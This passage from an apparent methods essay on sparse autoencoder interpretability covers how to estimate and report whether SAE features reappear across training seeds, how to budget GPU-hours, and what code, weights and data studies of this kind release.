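| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | 68% | 87% |
| 0 of 1 | 0 | 4% | 40% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.22 | 77% | 90% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.03 | 10% | 65% |
| 0 of 2 | 0 | Under 1% | 24% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 89% | 94% |

Two matches justify forecasting a chance of about 90% that the next run will also match, although the interval alone still includes a match rate of 0.22. They are strong evidence because an unstable feature with a match rate of 0.02 would match twice in a row only once in 2,500 attempts. A single miss is even more informative about stability, since it cuts the probability that the feature is stable from 52% to 4%, so one extra seed is a good first test.

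The calculation is rough because features in the middle group don't all have the same rate. If their rates range from 0.05 to 0.95, the probability of stability after two matches could be as low as 69%, and the forecast for the next run could be as high as 97%.

The starting percentages also vary between SAEs. In Gerasimov and colleagues' widest SAE on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, 47% of features were unstable and 32% were stable. With the same typical rates, two matches would still give a forecast of 90%, but two misses would give 6% instead of 24%. A study that uses this method should name the SAEs behind its starting percentages and report the raw count of matches, so readers can redo the calculation.

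A feature's description can improve the starting estimate of how likely the feature is to be unstable, without extra work. Among the well-described features in Gerasimov and colleagues' stable and unstable groups, 13% were unstable. Their published percentages imply that the share rises to about 35% for features whose description contains the word "substring".

A feature's reappearance in new SAEs is not reliable evidence of reproducibility if the researcher picked the feature because it reappeared. Suppose ten candidate features each have a reappearance rate of 0.5. If they reappear independently, the chance that at least one of them reappears in both of two runs is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%. The researcher should choose the feature before looking at the new SAEs, or report how many candidates there were.

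### Three ways to spend 36 GPU-hours

At Korznikov and colleagues' training speed, 36 hours on an A100 would be enough to train one SAE on 1.5 billion tokens, three on 500 million each, or 30 on 50 million each. The best choice depends on the claim the study makes.

| Claim | One long run | Three standard runs | 30 short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has this meaning or effect in this SAE | Best | Good | Poor, because the features are still changing |
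| The dictionary is stable on average | No evidence | Good estimate | Precise estimate, but only for short training |
| This feature would be found again | No evidence | Two comparisons | 29 comparisons, but misses are ambiguous |
| A new training method is more stable than an old one | No evidence | Too few runs for two methods | 15 runs per method, but only for short training |

One long training run suits a researcher who only wants to understand that SAE or steer with it. It is a poor way to make features reproducible, because some features stay unstable even after much longer training, and a researcher with one run can't tell which ones.

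Using many short runs risks undertraining each SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs recovered only 29% of the reference SAE's features after 50 million tokens, and a run with fewer training steps could do worse. If a feature found in one short run also appears in all 29 others, the lower bound on its rate is 0.90, which is strong evidence that short runs find it reliably. If it is missing from most of them, longer training might still have found it.

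Three standard runs are the best default for a study that makes claims about particular features. The quality is no lower than with a single standard run, and researchers can compare each feature against two other runs.

An analyst with a published SAE can do slightly better, because it serves as the anchor and all three new runs count as comparisons. Three matches then give a lower bound of 0.37. The new SAEs should use the same layer, width, SAE type and kind of text as the published one. If these differ, a match is still encouraging, but a miss could come from the settings instead of the seed.

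Training SAEs together can make the choice much easier. At the rate of the 30 Gemma-2-2B SAEs in the first section, 36 GPU-hours would be enough for about 30 standard runs instead of three. The savings would be smaller for very wide SAEs, because training the SAEs themselves takes more of the time. All the SAEs also have to fit in memory together.

A study that tests claims about association or causation in a published SAE doesn't need to spend any of its budget on training. The GPT-2 keys study took ten minutes on a laptop, which could run it more than 200 times in 36 hours, so compute didn't limit it to eight objects. The time would be better spent on new objects, control edits, and enough prompts to detect the expected effect.

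### What each claim needs

The table lists the minimum a study should report for each kind of claim from the first section. The last column shows how a cautious reader should interpret the claim if the report is incomplete.

| Claim | Minimum report | If this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | Language model, layer, SAE, feature number, and examples of weak and strong activations | Treat it as an anecdote that nobody else can check |
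| Its label is right | This feature's own score on fresh text, including similar text that shouldn't activate it | Treat the label as a guess based on the strongest activations |
| It is associated with a behaviour | Number of features searched, selection rule, number of distinct topics or objects, and effect size with an interval on new prompts | Expect a smaller effect, possibly due to a single word |
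| It causes the behaviour | Size of the edit, number of prompts where the feature is active, effect with an interval, and the same for control edits | Treat it as an association |
| It would be found again | Number of new training seeds, anything else that differed, matching rule, and number of matches | Treat the claim as limited to one SAE |

If a study omits an item, the reader should accept only the weaker claim that the evidence supports, although the stronger claim may still be true. A causal test and a seed comparison can't substitute for each other, however carefully either is done.

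Two additions apply to several rows. A study that claims a feature reflects something the language model learned needs a control, such as a partly random SAE. If the researcher recorded predictions in advance, the study should give the date and list any departures from the plan.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends that studies making claims about the whole dictionary report four things together: reconstruction, decoder similarity compared with a random baseline, agreement between activations on held-out text, and a test against synthetic data or downstream effects. A study of one feature can skip the average and report that feature's decoder and activation similarity to its match.

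Raw counts are especially useful to readers, who can calculate an interval from "42 of 45" but not from "93.3%". Likewise, reporting "a match in two of two new SAEs, with decoder similarities of 0.91 and 0.84" instead of "the feature is stable" lets readers apply a stricter threshold than 0.7.

### What to release

Bai and colleagues also tested how well an AI evaluator can judge a project without running its code. Its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%. The humans took 2.2 hours per project even with the code, so few reviewers will reconstruct a study from its text. A small SAE study can release nearly everything it used:

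- **Code and software versions**, with a short guide to which script produces which result. Missing files and unstated rules for selecting data were among the problems that Bai and colleagues' agent found.
- **Prompts**, as well as the program that generated them. A prompt seed recreates the same prompts only if the program and its word lists stay the same.
- **SAE weights**, or the exact name and version of a published SAE. An SAE with 16,384 features on GPT-2 small takes up about 100 MB, so even three seeds are easy to share.
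- **Feature numbers**, which are meaningless without the weights.
- **Training seeds and prompt seeds**, reported separately. The study should also state whether a new training seed changes only the initial weights or the order of the data too.
- **Feature activations for each prompt**, which let readers try another test without running the language model.

A study should take particular care to report where in the model its activations come from. Bloom's layer-8 SAE reads the residual stream as it enters layer 8 of GPT-2, while Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs read it as it leaves layer 7. If both count layers from zero, as they appear to, these are the same vectors despite the different layer numbers.

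A typical feature of Bloom's SAE would probably reappear in a new training run. Bloom's is a ReLU SAE with about 65 active features per token, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a ReLU SAE with 62. The comparison is rough because Bloom's SAE is wider and had less training.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of the keys feature is a good example for laptop projects to follow. They released their code, all 300 prompts, the ablation scripts and a table of 24,576 feature activations for each prompt. They also specified the SAE, the exact location of the activations, the feature number, the machine and all five prompt seeds. Readers can therefore analyse the original run in ways the study didn't.

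The released table seems to cover only that run. It is 28 MB, so tables for the other four seeds would have added only about 112 MB and let readers follow feature 17,491 across all five seeds.

People who publish SAEs could solve much of the seed problem by also releasing versions trained with two extra seeds for at least some layers. An analyst could then compare a feature's decoder direction with every direction in the other two dictionaries, which takes seconds on a laptop. One organisation would train the extra SAEs once, and every later study could report both comparisons.

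### The case against heavy requirements

Critics have good reasons to resist more rules. Exploration produces many ideas that fail, and testing each of them with several seeds would waste compute. The extra runs would burden a student with one old GPU more than they would a company.

Researchers can also follow reporting rules without knowing what purpose they serve. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval". He understands why drug regulators demand statistical tests, but argues that nobody has explained why, or whether, the NeurIPS guidelines make things better. He asks why readers should care about normal approximations if he just runs his code ten times.

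Recht singles out a rule against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The rule catches a real mistake in small SAE studies, as the accuracy figures in the keys study showed. But his broader point is still reasonable, because a researcher can satisfy a checklist with an accurate error bar for the wrong source of variation.

Reporting requirements should depend on the claim. An exploratory study can report one feature from one SAE if it states "we used one SAE and did not test other training seeds" and claims nothing about other SAEs. The researcher needs more seeds only to claim that the language model itself contains the feature, and can wait until the feature has passed tests that need less compute. Training one more SAE with a different seed would then expose many of the unstable features.

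NeurIPS (2026) has a category for highly original ideas that one paper can't fully validate, but reviewers must still check that the claims have strong support. The guidelines contrast this category with workshop papers, which may present ideas with only partial support, so a workshop is a natural place for a single-seed finding.

Even with this compromise, people who cite the work may leave out its caveats. They may mention "the apology feature in GPT-2" without adding that it came from one SAE. Stating the limitation beside the claim in the abstract would help more than putting it in an appendix.

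The original researcher also can't count on someone else to run the missing check. NeurIPS accepts papers on negative results, but expects them to be surprising, backed by deeper analysis and important to the field. A report that one feature did not reappear in a new SAE would rarely qualify.
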